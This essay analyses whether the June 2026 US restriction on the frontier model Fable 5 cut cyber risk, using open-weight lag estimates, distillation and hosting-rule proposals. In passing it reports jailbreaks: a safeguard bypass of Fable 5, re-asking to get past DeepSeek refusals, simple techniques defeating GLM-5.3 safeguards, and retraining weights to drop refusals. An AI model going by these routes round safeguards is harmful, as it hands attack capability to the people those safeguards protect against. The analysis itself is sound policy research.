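A ban in a single country provides better evidence because researchers can compare that country with its neighbors. At the end of March 2023, after an order from Italy's data-protection authority, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed that Italians increased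 their use of tools to bypass the block.

So Italian users adapted within days in 2023, but many seem to have returned to ChatGPT itself. In June 2026, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere, so its customers couldn't use a VPN to reach it and had to change models. They had far more good models to choose from than Italian programmers had in 2023.

### Ordinary use and dangerous use

When a company moves its customer-service software to DeepSeek, the token count for Chinese models rises, but the risk of a cyberattack barely changes. The effect on safety depends on whether people who wanted a dangerous ability could get it from another model.

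Attackers could get the ability that prompted the June order without using Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the older Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced the results of the Fable 5 bypass. In the earlier formula, the substitute was about as risky as the original (*b* was about 1) and anyone could switch, so a restriction aimed at that ability alone could remove almost no risk.

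Officials may have been worried that a worse bypass would defeat all of Fable 5's safeguards and give the public the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. No open-weight model offered that ability in June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cybersecurity. Whether the order made sense therefore depends on whether the Amazon bypass was a warning of worse ones. Anthropic denies that it was, and the government has never explained the matter in public.

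On 70 short hacking tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. That gap is smaller than the nearly seven months in the simulated attacks described earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper. One long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got around the refusal by asking a few more times.

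Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that open-weight progress had already made the dispute over who should have Mythos irrelevant. This was premature, though much closer to correct by the end of the summer. In June, the best open-weight model matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI had recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability when Mythos Preview arrived.

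In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, it scored 84.5% and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored lower than both on a harder test of building attacks. Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, but after two weeks it ended the restriction and released the weights (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

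*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this contrast. But the exact percentage matters little, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

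### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

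The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, a longer lag than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index built from hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI had put the lag in general ability at four months on average early in the year.

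| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

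Part of the difference between the two lags comes from their dates, so they don't show that dangerous abilities spread half as fast as ordinary ones. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out around the end of July. If no better open-weight model had followed, it would have been about 175 days behind by mid-October, close to Barry's figure for hacking.

### What a restriction can buy

Once people can download a model with the same ability, restricting the original only affects which supplier they use. A restriction that starts on the day a model is ready can therefore delay wider access to that ability by at most the lag before a downloadable model matches it. If the restriction starts after the model has been public for a month, the maximum delay is a month shorter. The actual delay may be shorter still, because outsiders can gain access to the restricted model, as the Discord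 group did with Mythos Preview on its first day.

The best case to examine is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights a little under 150 days later, around the end of August. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models comparable at building complete attacks. They also report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

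A vulnerability stops being useful to attackers only after someone writes a repair and users install it. Suppose that partners found 10,000 flaws at a steady rate over the 150 days before the open-weight model arrived, and that each repair took 60 days to reach users. Repairs for the 6,000 flaws found in the first 90 days would have arrived in time. Doubling the lag to 120 days would have cut the number of timely repairs by two-thirds, to 2,000, because only flaws found in the first 30 days would have been repaired in time.

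Delays in delivering repairs also create risk. In a test reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that Firefox's developers had written but not yet delivered to users. Defenders who find thousands of flaws but deliver the repairs slowly may be showing attackers which flaws to exploit.

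By this measure the June order achieved very little. It kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days, too short to finish a single repair in the example, and for two weeks it kept defenders from using Mythos 5 at all. The order also gave Anthropic time to retrain its classifier, which is a better argument for it, but Anthropic could probably have done that while keeping the rest of the model available, by blocking more cybersecurity requests until the new classifier was ready.

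### Distillation

A restriction could gain more time than the current lag if it slowed the arrival of substitutes. It would most likely do this by hindering distillation, since a developer needs accounts, possibly thousands, to train on a stronger model's answers. KrASIA reported that in mid-June Anthropic asked US senators to act against Alibaba, which it accused of "the largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic.

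Sources disagree about how closely a distilled model can match the original. A White House memo of April 23 said that models made by unauthorized distillation look comparable on some tests but don't match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the memo and replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

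Like a vetted customer list, a classifier can make distillation harder. If it blocks hacking questions, anyone trying to copy the model gets no hacking answers to train on. But Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, and Z.ai still matched much of its hacking ability within five months. Z.ai may have had a hidden source of answers. More probably, its model became good at hacking by becoming good at programming, which it could learn from public code and from models anyone can buy. If so, withholding one model's answers only slightly slows the spread of a dangerous ability.

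The US government has also weakened its case for treating distillation as theft. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points out that the Justice Department told a court on September 1 that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, while Washington calls Chinese companies' training on American models' answers a "malicious attack". The government could defend both positions, for example by stressing that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. But other countries have less reason to help enforce a rule that the United States applies selectively.

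### Have developers moved?

There is no public sign that a leading American developer moved abroad because of the 2026 restrictions. Developers are much harder to move than users because they need enormous computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The June 12 letter would also still have applied to Anthropic if it had moved, since the company needed a license to export either model.

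Chinese developers are also short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Releasing the weights could let companies with more computing power run the model for their own customers. A model developed in Beijing can therefore win American users while running on computers in Virginia.

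The order may instead affect where people build the next generation of models. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would look at alternatives from Mistral, Cohere and Chinese developers until the United States explained its criteria. South Korea is already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. But many governments wanted their own AI before June, and it will take years to see whether the shutdown changed how much they spend on it.

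### What controls on open-weight models could do

If open-weight models limit what a restriction can achieve, governments may try to restrict those models too. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The US government could most easily review American models before their developers release the weights. Such reviews would do little at present, because attackers denied an American model could download a better one from China. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails the Chinese leader by about three months on Raschka's measure. Reviews could also push more American companies to use Chinese models.

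A rule for hosting companies would reach more people. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most businesses will pay a cloud company to run a model that large. The host controls access to its copies, so the government could require American hosts to use a classifier and keep records when they offer a model with strong hacking abilities.

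Attackers could still rent servers abroad or buy their own, so such a rule would mostly affect ordinary customers, which is a reason to keep its conditions light. Requiring hosts to drop Chinese models completely would give those customers a strong reason to look for unmonitored hosts. Most customers would never notice a rule that only required hosts to block attacks, and careless attackers would still lose the most convenient way to run the model.

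Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested sanctions on foreign models whose makers stole American technology. Sanctions could deter large companies from using a model, but Kristy Loke, a fellow at MATS Research, told Bloomberg that banning one would be "very different" from banning Huawei's 5G equipment in 2018. Customs officers can stop a shipment of antennas at a port, but not a model download. eWeek warns that a crackdown could replace visible dependence on Chinese models with hidden dependence.

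Controls on advanced chips and fraudulent accounts can lengthen the lag between a closed model and a comparable open-weight one, which makes every restriction on a closed model more valuable. Moonshot's trouble serving Kimi K3 suggests that chips still limit what Chinese companies can do.

### Data that would settle the dispute

OpenRouter could answer most of the question about ordinary use with its existing records, by comparing accounts that used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 with similar accounts that didn't. GLM-5.2 and low prices would attract both groups, so any extra switching among the Fable 5 accounts would probably be due to the shutdown.

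Suppose the Fable 5 accounts sent the model 100 million tokens a day before the shutdown. Afterward, relative to the comparison group, they send 60 million more a day to older Claude models, 10 million more to other American models and 15 million more to Chinese ones. The remaining 15 million disappear. Leakage would then be 15% to Chinese models and 25% to all of Anthropic's competitors. OpenRouter could repeat the comparison after July 1 to see how many accounts came back. Researchers would need to correct for price, because someone who switches to a cheaper model may use more tokens to do the same work.

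To learn whether restrictions pushed attackers to other models, investigators would have to identify the models used in attacks. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream did this in one case, finding that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A single case can't show a trend, but a record of the model used in every serious attack would show whether attacks with open-weight models rose after each new restriction and whether attacks with closed models fell by as much.

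Researchers could also find out whether restrictions lengthen the lag by testing each new open-weight model on the day its weights come out, both on abilities that American developers sell freely and on abilities that they withhold. If open-weight models consistently gained the withheld abilities two or three months after the others, restrictions would be delaying substitutes by more than the general lag suggests. If they gained both at the same time, restrictions would be doing little to slow the substitutes.
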